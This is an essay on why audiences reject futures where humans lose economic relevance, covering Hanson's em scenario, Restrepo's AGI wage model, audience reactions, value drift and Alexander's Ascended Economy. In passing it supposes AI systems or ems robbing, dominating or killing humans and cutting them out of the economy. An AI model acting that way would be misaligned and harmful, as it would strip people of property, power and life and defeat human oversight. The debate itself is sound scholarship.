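# Why people reject futures in which humans lose economic relevance, and what their rejection shows

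## Futures without a market for human work, and how audiences respond

Humans become economically irrelevant when their work adds so little to production that they cannot live on what it earns. Forecasts of this usually begin with machines that can do every human job at a lower cost. Economists and futurists disagree about whether that will happen, how soon, and whether humans would end up rich or destitute. Many people reject such a future when they hear it described, and some still do after the speaker explains that humans would be rich.

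It is a little puzzling that people reject a future of rich, idle humans. People usually judge an outcome by how it affects them, people they know and ways of life they know, and a forecast about wealthy strangers a century from now gives them very little to judge on those grounds. Perhaps the future is too strange, or listeners expect the rich humans to lose their property before long, or people need to be needed. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing fairly precisely what people are rejecting.

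### The em scenario

*The Age of Em* (2016), a book by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is probably the most detailed forecast of this kind. An em is a working computer emulation of a particular human brain. Anyone with the hardware and a copy of the file can make more copies and run them faster or slower than a human brain.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes how a future without a market for human work could come about. In its scenario, sometime in the next century or so, technicians scan a brain at microscopic detail and simulate it neuron by neuron. If the simulation, called an em, is good enough, it turns inputs into outputs just as the original brain did, so it can do the original person's job. A company with a thousand openings for programmers could then copy one excellent programmer a thousand times instead of finding a thousand people. Every other employer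 could do the same, so only the supply of computers would limit the supply of workers.

Wages then fall to subsistence level, where they just cover the cost of keeping the worker running, which for an em is mainly hardware. In a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson compares this result to Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that wages sink towards subsistence whenever population can grow faster than output. Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new openings, and that ems have not organised to avoid competing with one another. Skill does not keep wages up, because a copy of the best lawyer costs no more to make than a copy of an average one. Hanson expects the pay premium for being clever or healthy to mostly disappear.

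In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for a research group on the digital economy, Hanson described a future economy of ems, which are computer emulations of human brains. In his scenario, most ems are copies of the best few hundred humans and typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Many are "spurs", copies that last a few hours, do one task and then end or retire. All humans must retire quickly, though collectively they are rich and get richer fast. The whole era may last only a year or two of ordinary time, and Hanson does not claim to know what follows.

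Hanson argues that humans kept some jobs after earlier waves of automation because the machines were very unlike people, so people and machines were each better at many tasks. But ems are so similar to humans that an em that beats a person at one job probably beats that person at nearly all of them. He compares humans in this position to horses after the arrival of the car.

### Why the wage has a ceiling and savings do not

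As a hypothetical example, suppose the hardware to run an em costs $2 an hour, and the em does in an hour exactly what a certain person does. No employer will pay that person more than $2 an hour, because the em does the same work for that price. If the hardware cost drops to $1, the most an employer will pay drops to $1 too. Suppose also that the person needs $80 a day for food, housing and other expenses. At $2 an hour, an eight-hour day brings in $16, and even working all twenty-four hours would bring in only $48. The person might find a job easily, but it could not support them.

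Investments behave differently. Suppose the person owns $100,000 of assets that grow in step with the economy, and the economy doubles every month. The assets are worth $6.4 million after six months and $409.6 million after a year. These numbers are invented too, but monthly doubling is within the range Hanson considers. He reasons that a machine shop today can make machines similar to its own in quality, quantity and value in roughly one to three months, and that with plentiful labour and further innovation the economy might double every month, week or even day. A person who owns no assets would gain nothing this way, and Hanson advises everyone to hold assets or insurance before the change comes.

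The ceiling on wages holds at any growth rate, but the investment returns that would make people rich depend heavily on fast growth. Today's economy doubles about every fifteen years, and at that pace $100,000 earns a little under $5,000 in its first year. The person in the example would need about $420,000 to live on returns of $20,000 a year. In *The Age of Em*, a reply to Hanson in Caplan's newsletter Bet On It, Caplan puts the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million at best, even if ems arrive, because zoning, regulation and scarce resources would each slow growth. Hanson answered that similar obstacles also delayed farming and industry but eventually gave way. If Caplan is right, the prediction of comfortable investment income is much shakier than the prediction about wages, although slower growth would probably also slow the fall in hardware costs.

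### The general case

The ceiling does not need emulated brains. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives it for any technology that can do all economically valuable work. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. For each type of work ω he writes

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

where X is the amount of work done, L is human labour, Q is the computing power assigned to the task, and α is the computing power it takes to replace one person at it. For a job that computers cannot do at all, α is infinite. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the state in which α is finite for every kind of work. He also assumes that total computing power, or compute, grows without limit.

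Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. His examples include energy, food, logistics and science. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity while everything else grows. As examples, he suggests hospitality, literature, crafts, judicial work and possibly the work of academic economists.

All bottleneck work ends up automated in this model. Suppose people kept one bottleneck task for themselves. The number of people is fixed while compute keeps growing, so the human task would become scarcer and dearer relative to everything else, until it paid to put computers on it as well. After that point, in the simple case where all work is a bottleneck, output is

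Y = A × (Q + ΣCEU(s)·H(s))

Here H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and CEU(s) is their "compute-equivalent", the computing power needed to replace one of them at the most demanding task they can do. A is the output that one more unit of compute yields. People therefore contribute to output as a small addition to the stock of computers would, and the wage for skill s settles at A × CEU(s). Workers in supplementary jobs that nobody has automated earn less than the value of their compute-equivalent, since at any higher wage an employer would switch to machines.

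Much of today's work may never be important enough to automate, a point Fortune (2026) picked up from the paper. Those jobs could survive, and some would be familiar and pleasant, but the point is somewhat less comforting because their wages would stop growing with the economy.

The most obvious objection is that people will always pay for a human therapist or nurse. Restrepo replies that enough computing power can make up for any deficit, so a job that needs a "human touch" is one that takes more compute to replace (a high α). A therapist's patients may accept that substitute. His reply is weaker where customers are paying specifically for a person to do the work, because no amount of compute can provide that, and his premise fails for those jobs.

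Labour's share of income cannot exceed the share of total compute that human brains provide, which falls towards zero as total compute grows. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and a possible long-run total of 10⁵⁴ for all computers. With eight billion people, labour's share of income would then be less than one part in 10²⁶.

Present economies are far from this. Restrepo uses a 2023 estimate that all existing computers together perform 10²¹ operations a second, which matches between 1,000 and 100,000 human brains. Even if the software for every job existed today, labour would still receive more than 99.99% of income under his formula. Computing capacity has grown since 2023, but a thousandfold increase would still leave it at little more than 1% of the human total. This comparison counts only hardware, and a single occupation can lose its pay long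 before labour's share of total income changes much. Restrepo also argues that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today.

How automation affects workers depends on whether computing power or software limits it. If computing power is the limit, firms automate gradually, and people move from task to task while total wages rise. If software is the limit, each breakthrough takes effect at once. Workers whose skill was the only remaining way to do an essential job earn a large premium until a program can do it, and then their wages drop suddenly.

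Restrepo is more optimistic than Hanson about the level of wages. He argues that total wages cannot fall below what they were before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would earn at least their old wages. If the new economy uses everyone efficiently, moving them cannot raise output, so they must already be producing at least as much where they are.

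It is hard to see how both this and the $2 wage can be right. They differ partly because Restrepo's result covers workers as a group, so people with a particular skill can still lose, but mainly because his argument treats compute and human skill as the only scarce inputs. If land or energy is also scarce, the zone without AGI has to bid against the data centres for it, and Restrepo accepts that the argument then no longer holds. He adds that AGI would help expand the supply of such inputs, and that wages and the returns to land and other scarce inputs would still rise when taken together. He also notes that people own the land, but not everyone does, so the difference between a rise in wages and a rise in this combined income matters to a tenant with no savings.

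In *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise its economic definition of AGI and call its predictions striking. They correctly describe these as predictions about a world with both AGI and abundant computing power.

### Four losses in one word

"Irrelevance" runs together at least four things that people might lose.

Wages are the simplest loss. Ordinary pensioners have already lost theirs and may be content. Ownership means a claim on what the machines produce, through shares, land or a public entitlement. Political power means a say in the rules, including those that protect ownership. The remaining loss, which is harder to name, is that what humans do or fail to do would no longer largely decide how things go, as it does now. This could happen even if people kept their incomes, investments and votes.

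In Hanson's scenario, human wages and the importance of human activity disappear almost at once. Humans keep what they own, at least for a while. Hanson calls it a "reasonable hope" that ems who share laws and financial institutions with humans will be reluctant to rob them, but Caplan calculates from Hanson's own premises that the chance of ems robbing humans is around 40% per year. It is least clear who would hold political power. Caplan reads the book as leaving humans ultimately in charge. According to one critic, however, an early draft gave minds that ran 1,000 times faster 1,000 times the voting power, which would soon leave human votes with almost no weight.

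Restrepo's model has a different pattern of losses. Wages survive but become a vanishing share of income. Restrepo leaves open who owns the compute, and mentions a universal income and public ownership of compute as two ways to spread the gains. The model does not include politics. At the end of the paper, he dwells on the fourth loss. He writes that work gave people the sense that they would be missed, and that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed."

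### What Hanson saw in his audiences

Hanson has described the reaction to such futures several times. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, after the release of ChatGPT, he drew on four decades among futurists and their audiences. He says most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone shows them a distant one in plausible detail, and then they quickly change their minds and become deeply uncomfortable. They usually take comfort in believing that it is science fiction and can't really happen. He thinks chatbots weakened that belief, and that the public might now vote to stop the change, much as he says it voted down nuclear energy.

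In his exchange with Caplan, he reports that many people responded to his talks by complaining that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action. They complained even when they understood that humans could for a while own most of the em world and direct how its spare resources were used.

If this is accurate, it matters because it separates the loss of property from the other losses. These listeners had accepted, for the sake of argument, that humans would keep their property, and they objected anyway. But this is one speaker's report, and Hanson gives no counts and no record of what each audience heard. The people who speak up after a talk about robots ruling the Earth may well be the most upset in the room. Hanson also has a reason to favor the observation, since it supports his view that progress has depended on the public not seeing what was coming. And his listeners may have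 understood that humans could own most of the wealth without believing that they would keep it.

Caplan finds the complaint silly. He asks whether it makes sense to feel bad for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't personally assemble cars. The comparison deals well with wages and ownership, but it doesn't really address the audiences' complaint. The shareholder is free to do something else that matters while other people assemble the cars and run the company. In the em world, very little that matters is left for any human to do.

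Caplan also offers a rival explanation, that Hanson frightens people with his choice of words. In Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he wonders how Hanson expects readers to react to hearing that ordinary humans will be "sidelined" and earn "zero wages". In a 2016 Econlib post, he argues that the forecast, in plain English, is that biological humans have a great life. Hanson says he took the wording from people who had complained to him, to acknowledge their concerns. If so, the words did not cause the original complaints, though they could easily have made later readers more hostile. Telling the same story to two groups in different language would help settle the matter, but Hanson's talks were not set up that way.

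Robin Hanson claims that his book *The Age of Em* "violates a standard taboo" by assuming that society will mostly fail to prevent outcomes many people find lamentable, such as robots dominating the world and humans losing the ability to earn wages. Once people have framed something as a problem for society to solve, he says, it is taboo to discuss calmly what happens if society fails, except to scare others into trying harder. Because this taboo concerns what people may discuss, an angry response to the book is weak evidence about which future they want. Someone could think the world Hanson describes is dreadful and see nothing wrong with describing it, or could take offence at the description without having a settled view of that world.

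Such anger can be mixed, as it was for Nikola Danaylov, who hosts the Singularity Weblog's interview series and is the critic who reported the rule on voting power. After reading a draft, Danaylov (2013) asked in *Robin Hanson (part 2)* whether the work was social science or "extremist politics in disguise". He also objected to fully private law and policing, to collective punishment, and to deleting ems who cannot pay their storage fees, which he likened to shooting a tenant who falls behind on the rent. Writing as Socrates (2016), in *The Age of Em*, he called the finished version the "best worst book" he had read in a long while, an "efficiency utopia" and a dangerous scenario. Most of his criticism concerns political power and the treatment of ems, and hardly any of it concerns human wages. He also took the book to describe a humanity that has starved or become "a tool of our tools",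 so he was not rejecting the future of rich humans that Caplan found there.

In one case, an audience voted on such a future. The Soho Forum's *2016 Events* records that on October 17, 2016, Hanson and Caplan debated the resolution "Robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages" in front of a New York audience. Skenazy (2016), in *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, reports that polls before and after the debate found exactly as many people switching from no to yes as from yes to no. Her column gives no percentages.

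The vote is weak evidence of whether people welcome such a future, because the resolution was about whether the forecast is true. A listener who was horrified by the forecast could still vote yes. The two speakers also disagreed about the word "dominate". Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had used it so weakly that tractors already "dominate" agriculture. The audience was not typical either, since the forum picks topics of interest to libertarians, according to *What happens when the robots take over?*, a longer version of the column in Mamaroneck Review. Such polls are also imprecise. The forum's moderator, Gene Epstein, concedes in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that voters can game them, and Caplan notes on Econlib that a debater whose position starts with no supporters cannot lose.

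Another New York debate that year produced a much larger swing. The motion was that people should not trust the promise of artificial intelligence. The *Vice* article *How to Turn NPR Fans Into Artificial Intelligence Cynics* (Matsakis, 2016) reports that the vote moved from 30% for, 41% against and 29% undecided to 59% for, 30% against and 11% undecided. That looks like the souring Hanson describes, but an online poll on the same motion went the other way, with 87 votes against and 57 for. The reporter also switched, having stopped believing that AI would save the world in any meaningful way. That is doubt about whether a promised future will arrive, which is different from disliking that future.

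In Skenazy's account, Hanson answered the audience's disbelief at the Soho Forum by agreeing that ems sound bizarre. But he argued that a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago could not have understood, let alone believed, that people would one day see and talk to each other across an ocean.

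## The view that people reject these futures because they are strange

Hanson used the farmer of a thousand years ago to explain why audiences do not believe his forecasts, and he explains why they dislike them in much the same way. Almost any distant future would look strange to people alive now, he thinks, and people recoil from what is strange. He has made the case in posts, essays and debates, and it comes to roughly this:

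1. People dislike almost any distant future once someone describes it to them in plausible detail.
2. Human cultures change so much that our descendants would have values alien to ours even if nobody built thinking machines.
3. People would therefore dislike a future without such machines about as much as a future with them, if they saw both equally clearly.
4. So their dislike does not mark out the machine future as worse, and it deserves little weight.

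If he is right, his listeners' complaint was never about money, which explains why they kept complaining after they had accepted that humans would be rich.

### Whether people dislike every distant future

Hanson bases his claim that people dislike nearly all detailed futures mostly on his decades of watching audiences. At least one opponent accepts a version of it. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases, as he warns readers, three debates between Hanson and people who worry about AI. In one, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI will very likely destroy everything of value, agrees that most people would at first find the world of a billion years from now repellent. But he adds that they would want its abundance combined with values closer to their own, and he thinks that people who could see a world with plentiful nuclear power would recognise it as good.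 So on his account, people can distinguish what they like in a strange future from what they don't.

If people dislike nearly all detailed futures, their rejection of a particular one is weak evidence that it is bad. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all detailed futures are bad, and that people reject 95% of the bad ones and 90% of the good ones. A rejection then raises the chance that a future is bad from 50% to about 51%, and Hanson would be right to ignore it. If people reject 95% of the bad ones but only 40% of the good ones, the chance rises to about 70%. Hanson's anecdotes don't show which case is closer to the truth, because they mostly concern his own forecasts, which contain plenty to dislike on any view, and include no comparison with detailed futures that most people would expect to enjoy.

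It is also unclear whether knowing more detail about these futures makes people fear them more. Hanson has credited past progress partly to people's ignorance of how much their world would change. But in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) attributes hostility to AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change that ignorance makes worse. Both could be true if ignorance comforts people who don't expect such a future but frightens those who do.

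### Far mode

One of Hanson's explanations for the dislike is far mode, his name for the way people think about distant things, abstractly and in moral terms. He adapted it from construal-level theory in social psychology, which holds that people think about something more abstractly the further away it is in time, space or likelihood. Someone planning dinner with relatives next week thinks about shopping and allergies, while someone imagining family life in 2150 is more likely to think about what a family ought to be. In far mode, a listener would judge the em world mainly by whether it is right to copy a person, and hardly at all by what an em's daily life is like. That fits a finding by the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues that people judge imagined future societies largely by how warm and moral their members would be.

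Far mode explains the moral tone of the reaction better than its timing. Hanson's audiences turn against the future when they hear the details, yet detail should move them toward their ordinary, practical way of thinking. In the debate with Mowshowitz he suggests almost the reverse, that people disapprove of strange futures in the abstract and might come to approve of them given time. Perhaps a forecast like *The Age of Em* adds detail without making the world feel any closer, so listeners judge a long list of specifics by distant ideals and find many of the specifics offensive. An experimenter could test this guess by giving one group an outline of the em world and another group a day in the life of a single em.

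Hanson also doubts that people know what they value in futures so far from the present. Debating Katja Grace, an AI researcher, he described a series of increasingly abstract tastes: a particular song, then hip hop, then music, then anything complex and skilful that people enjoy as they now enjoy music. A person might accept losing each one as long as the next survives, and Hanson sees no principle for where to stop. He says we infer what people value from their choices, and those choices have all been about familiar things. Grace answered that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value. That seems right, but it only helps people who know which level of abstraction they care about.

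### Fear of strangers, and AIs as descendants

Hanson argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that genetic and cultural evolution left people with a deep fear of strange and powerful others who live alongside them and might compete with them. In his view, recent advances triggered this fear by making human-level AI seem real. He thinks the fear is misplaced because AIs will be our descendants, and natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, even very different ones.

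Hanson needs a wide definition of a gene to call AIs descendants. He counts as your "genes" whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour, and says that most of those parts have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value laughter, love, music, law and democracy. When AIs help to build better AIs, they will tend to pass these tendencies on.

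He compares the fear of AI to a proposal to keep everyone on Earth because people in space would one day outnumber people on Earth and might kill them. He argues that evolution gives nobody a general reason to oppose space people before they exist, because they would be our descendants too. In the debate with Mowshowitz, he made the same point about factions. He calls factions based on family or region fertile, because favouring them tends to spread your genes or your culture. He thinks that favouring your own generation over later ones, or biological minds over artificial ones, spreads neither.

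*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, says Hanson fails to make a basic distinction, and he does move quickly between biological and cultural inheritance. One of his readers asked him to imagine animals that raise infants adopted at random from the whole population. They would have many "descendants", but selection would not favour the habit, because the adopted young would be no more likely than others to inherit it. Hanson can reply that culture often spreads by adoption, as from teachers to pupils. Still, a person has no reason to want something just because selection favours it, so Hanson's argument will mainly persuade people who already care how far their culture spreads.

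Hanson admits in passing that some hostility to space might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to do badly there. With AI, that exception could apply to many people, because most have no part in designing it and might reasonably expect little of themselves in particular to survive in it.

Hanson's own forecast also makes it harder to say that the fear misfires. He says we evolved to fear powerful strangers who live at the same time as us, and in his scenario ems and retired humans do coexist. He has written that if values change soon enough, we will overlap with our changed descendants and be in conflict with them while they hold more power. The fear would then serve roughly the purpose it evolved for. Ems are also an odd target for a fear that grows with strangeness, because they are copies of human minds. If audiences dislike the em world as much as a world run by unfamiliar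 machines, they must be objecting to more than the strangeness of the inhabitants.

### Alien values without machines

Hanson bases his claim about our descendants' values on three assumptions. The first is that human culture can take very different forms, as anthropologists have shown. The second is that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at a pace that roughly followed technology and the economy. The third is that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, the economy would double in under four months, and cultures would change as much in a decade as they now would in about five hundred years.

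Few people would deny that values have changed, and Hanson gives examples from gender, family, work, religion and fashion. He and Grace disagree about which kinds of values have changed, though neither offers a measurement. Grace suspects that most of the change is in instrumental values, the things people want as a means to something else, and that core values, such as enjoying one's experiences, have stayed much the same. Hanson replies that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people are bad at telling which of their own goals are only means.

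Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, told Hanson that the speed of change is the deciding factor. People might accept a change of 1% per generation even if it eventually led somewhere very different. An abrupt takeover is worse, partly because the people it replaces have less chance to influence what replaces them. Hanson has since written that he doesn't see why clock time should matter rather than the rate at which the important creatures experience events. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would find the change gradual, but a retired human would not.

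Hanson named three differences between a sudden AI takeover and ordinary cultural drift: what the descendants are made of, how fast they change, and how likely they are to respect the property of obsolete humans. Several of his readers objected that he had left out the most important difference. One remarked that "all humans die" seemed important and that his comparison did not highlight it. Another welcomed new technology in general but feared that superhuman AI would end the human race, much as humans have eliminated less intelligent species, so a general fear of change can't explain that reader's objection. Hanson also said that anyone who finds AIs much more dangerous must believe that human descendants would be far less likely to kill older generations, even if culture changed much faster, and he asked how sure people were of that.

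The question is fair, but we have some evidence on one side. Many old people have lived through rapid cultural change and kept their lives and pensions, but we have no such record for people who have handed most of their power to machines. The readers' objection cannot explain why some listeners granted that humans would be rich and complained anyway, because someone who expects everyone to die is not rejecting a future of rich, idle humans.

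### Carlsmith's reply

Hanson says that people who fear AI are "othering" it, and that "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong for their attitude. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's reconstruction of the charge, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to murder everyone, seize power or create a world without value. Hanson thinks these expectations are false, so he attributes the extra fear to favouritism towards one's own group.

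Carlsmith answers that some differences deserve fear. If Bob differs from you in liking to murder, it makes sense to worry when Bob gains power and to try to stop him. Carlsmith also points out that people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicts that AI will kill everyone, are generally happy to care about AIs' welfare and don't mind that they are made of silicon.

The charge therefore depends on whether AIs would behave much as future humans would. Hanson expects them to, because developers will design them for roles made for humans and the law will restrain them as it restrains us. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument, because an AI could fit into the human economy without having human values, and laws that protect humans may stop working if AIs hold most of the hard power. One of Carlsmith's readers thought he had missed Hanson's point that AIs need not act as a single bloc. The reader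 wrote that smart people could perhaps defeat everyone else, but they don't see themselves as a side. Another reader replied that without reliably aligned AIs, the result might look the same to humans whether or not the AIs were united.

Carlsmith concedes more about value drift, the change over generations in what people or their successors care about. He suspects that Hanson overestimates how much modern values would horrify the ancient Greeks if they had time to reflect. But he grants for the sake of argument that human values could drift, without any AI, until the world was worthless from our point of view, and he calls the worry "important and uncomfortable". His conclusion is nearly the opposite of Hanson's. If drift would ruin the human future as well as the AI one, people who care about the future have a reason to exert more control over both. Hanson's argument seems to me weakest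 here, because people could dislike both futures and be right about both.

Hanson often asks whether we are glad that the Greeks did not make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost any creature would be glad of the process that produced it, even one that wants to maximise suffering. He would instead ask whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection. They might be, if argument could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong. But Hanson denies that reasoning drives much of the change in values, so he is recommending a future that might horrify us even after we fully understood it. Carlsmith is still somewhat uncomfortable with controlling what future people value, and he thinks people who want to control the values of AIs should be too.

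Hanson does not accept every outcome either. He told Mowshowitz that a future of vast uniformity would be "pretty disappointing", and that he would regret AI if he would have preferred humanity to live a while longer and then go extinct.

### Caplan on wording and wages

Caplan's charge that Hanson's wording frightens people applies particularly well to the forecast that the "vast majority of people will live at the subsistence level", which Caplan cites on Econlib as an example of "lurid language". The people in that forecast are ems, and Hanson expects humans to be rich. A reader who does not yet think of an em as a person will probably take the forecast to mean mass human poverty, so the wording seems to add a fear that the scenario doesn't justify.

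But Caplan himself fears one version of the scenario. He thinks the future is bright for humans as long as the machines have robot-like minds. If ems are psychologically human, he expects them to do "terrible things" to the first humans they meet. The ems would live through years in a single day, develop a separate identity, and vastly outnumber a human minority that owned most of the wealth and contributed nothing. Hanson's ems are psychologically human, so describing the scenario in plainer English would not remove all the fear, even for Caplan.

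The two also argued about whether history offers any comfort. Hanson tells readers who find near-subsistence wages strange and perhaps scary that almost all animals live at that level, as did almost all humans until a few hundred years ago and as a billion people do today. In Bet On It, Caplan imagines saying this to a middle-class American whose child will earn a subsistence wage, and thinks the parent would feel even worse. Hanson replied that calling these facts "worth remembering" does not mean "don't worry", and that it isn't his job to make readers like the em world. Caplan called this a motte-and-bailey, a retreat from a bold claim to a modest one under attack. He said Hanson routinely presents the em world favourably, then, when someone objects, claims he is only describing it, and resumes his advocacy a few days later.

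Caplan's example counts against the view that people reject these futures because they are strange. If strangeness were the problem, learning that humans have usually lived at subsistence should reassure people. It doesn't reassure the parent in the example, who understands poverty and objects to it. People may care less about ems' wages than about their own children's, but some of what they dislike in the em world is familiar.

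### Hanson's later worry about human culture

Hanson still holds that fears about AI apply equally to other descendants. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) responds to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In Hanson's paraphrase, they argue that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. He replies that the same reasoning would condemn any descendants changed by training or natural selection. He also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, that training tells us nothing about later wants, and that all our influence must come early.

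Hanson's view of human cultural change has moved much further. In the debate with Grace, he said it was neither feasible nor fair to reduce the risk that our descendants will forget what we care about. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by someone who interviewed him, describes how his once very optimistic writing grew bleaker. He now thinks cultural evolution has broken down. In his account, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones and then to a single elite world culture. Wealth and peace mean cultures hardly ever die, and activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. He predicts that population will fall, innovation will stop in 50 to 100 years, and the descendants of insular, high-fertility groups such as the Amish will eventually build a new civilisation. In a 2024 talk, outlined in *Trying to understand Hanson's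 Cultural Drift argument*, he said the problem left him "scared".

This prediction weakens his earlier claim about a future without thinking machines. If innovation stops, only AI could bring about the fiftyfold acceleration. Values could still drift a long way, but probably over centuries.

It also puts Hanson in a position rather like that of his audiences. In *My Politics*, he says his key request is to save cherished parts of our culture from the civilisations that succeed it. He told his interviewer that he expects them to discard truth-seeking, which he holds sacred. A listener who wants humans to remain central is making a similar request. By Hanson's own account the successors will be better adapted, so it would not help him to say that he objects only to cultures that fail to adapt. His interviewer also suspected that it was circular to want to protect parts of a culture from natural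 selection when that same desire is supposed to be killing the culture.

He now hopes AI will be part of the remedy. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he is "a bit more optimistic", provided that human-level AI or ems arrive before our civilisation falls. He thinks people who refuse to let capitalism run more of human life may still let it run much of the world of AIs, where competition could keep AI cultures well adapted. He warns that people could block this if they love AIs enough to shield them from the market, or fear them enough to bind them to human culture. One commenter asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out altogether.

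## The view that competition would remove what people value

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who reviewed *The Age of Em* on Slate Star Codex, shares that commenter's fear that an economy of AIs could adapt by dropping humans altogether. He thinks an economy that rewards only efficiency would gradually lose whatever people care about, and could keep growing when nobody was left to benefit. If he is right, people who recoil from Hanson's forecast may be responding to a real loss that neither wealth nor familiarity would make up for.

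### The economy that serves no one

Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes that technology improves human life, its workers want to support their families, and its chief executive wants a very large yacht. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but people with other purposes run it, staff it and buy from it. He then changes the company step by step:

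1. Robots replace the workers, a program that evolves battery designs replaces the inventor, and an algorithm replaces the chief executive. Each change raises profits.
2. The human shareholders disappear, and banks lend the company money only to increase their own value.
3. The human customers disappear, and the company sells batteries for trucks that move raw materials around.
4. Every other company goes the same way, and no humans remain, because keeping them is inefficient.

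This economy could still open mines, build factories and perhaps settle other planets, and its growth figures would be high. Alexander calls it "utterly pointless", because nothing it makes reaches anyone who wants it for its own sake. He names it the Ascended Economy and credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Land, though he warns that he may be misreading Land, who doesn't consider it a dystopia.

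The claim that competition would remove customers is much weaker than the claim that it would remove workers, because an employer saves money by replacing a worker but a seller gains nothing by losing a buyer. Many of Alexander's readers questioned the claim about customers, and in a follow-up, Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, he admits that he "probably went too far". He reasons that the first companies had to sell to humans and later companies sell to those companies, so every chain of sales should end with a human. Ownership should also trace back to humans, since they put up the original money.

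Alexander still sees a few ways the chain could break. One company might turn steel into mining robots while another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two could trade forever, filling the universe with steel and robots. He doesn't know whether a whole economy could fall into such a loop, and he thinks it would happen only by accident, since no human would want to pay for it. Small mismatches might also add up. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and a consumer, and each serves the next slightly badly, the mine could end up doing something that helps nobody.

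Without such an accident, the economy would keep serving humans on an absurd scale. Alexander imagines a few billion people ordering glacier water from Pluto because they can't think what else to buy, which he says sounds pretty good. He doesn't expect this future, because he thinks superintelligent AI would transform the world first. But he thinks Hanson's other assumptions would lead to something like the Ascended Economy if the workers were not very human.

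### Editing the workers

Alexander's argument about workers is stronger. He imagines a spectrum from the present world to the Ascended Economy. Ems with leisure are somewhere in between, and ems without it are further along. Ems who can think only about their work are so near the Ascended Economy that he sees "almost no interesting difference" between the two.

In his book, Hanson suggests that many of the most productive ems might accept changes that greatly reduce their desire for sex and romance, since they don't need sex to reproduce and it takes time and attention. Alexander expects this to happen within about ten minutes of the first ems being created, because a high enough dose of an existing antidepressant already has much the same effect.

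His second edit would remove wandering attention. Stimulants such as Adderall already help people concentrate, but addiction and damage to health limit their use. An em has no body to damage, and its employer could restore it from a backup if its mind went wrong. Technicians could also apply the effect only to some parts of the brain. Alexander sees no reason why an employer would not then dose every worker, and he fears ems who cannot think about anything but work while on the job. Bosses might also control their workers' reward centres.

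If Caplan is right, employers may not need to edit anyone. He asks on Econlib why they wouldn't copy the most robot-like humans, the humble workaholics who have little personal life and never complain. Copying a few hundred people out of billions would let employers change the character of the typical worker through their choice of whom to copy.

Hanson expects more of human nature to survive. He told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that ems would inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans, and would keep most of those desires even where they no longer served a function. Tangled code is hard to edit without breaking something, which might delay the editing Alexander discusses but wouldn't prevent the selection Caplan describes.

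### Bostrom and Yudkowsky

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar process in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), twelve years before Alexander's review. In one of the paper's two scenarios about uploads, his word for ems, the uploads gradually stop doing their own thinking. An upload rents an arithmetic program to do its accounts, then a language program, and finally a program that manages its life. Some uploads would rather do things themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, but more efficient rivals outcompete them. Eventually the world might contain many brilliant systems but no conscious beings, which Bostrom calls "an uninhabited society".

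In the other scenario, which includes Alexander's edited ems, workers stay conscious but do nothing except intense, repetitive work. Humour, love, games, art and friendship disappear because minds without them produce more.

Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, retells the story of the outsourcing uploads in a list of ways technology could outgrow human limits. He compares competing AIs to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of RNA that became shorter and shorter in a laboratory because short strands copied faster. Like a longer strand, an AI that has to respect human life is at a disadvantage and might lose to one that doesn't.

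Bostrom is concerned because human desires already don't match what selection rewards. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks constantly. Hardly anyone does, because people evolved to want things like sex and raising children, but not to have a strong desire for reproductive success itself. Humans reproduce slowly, so this mismatch can last a long time. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so there would be many more chances for selection to correct it.

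He claims only that we have no strong reason to expect things to go well. He also allows that minds organised roughly like ours might be the most efficient, since a mathematics program, for example, may work well only with a language program built to fit it.

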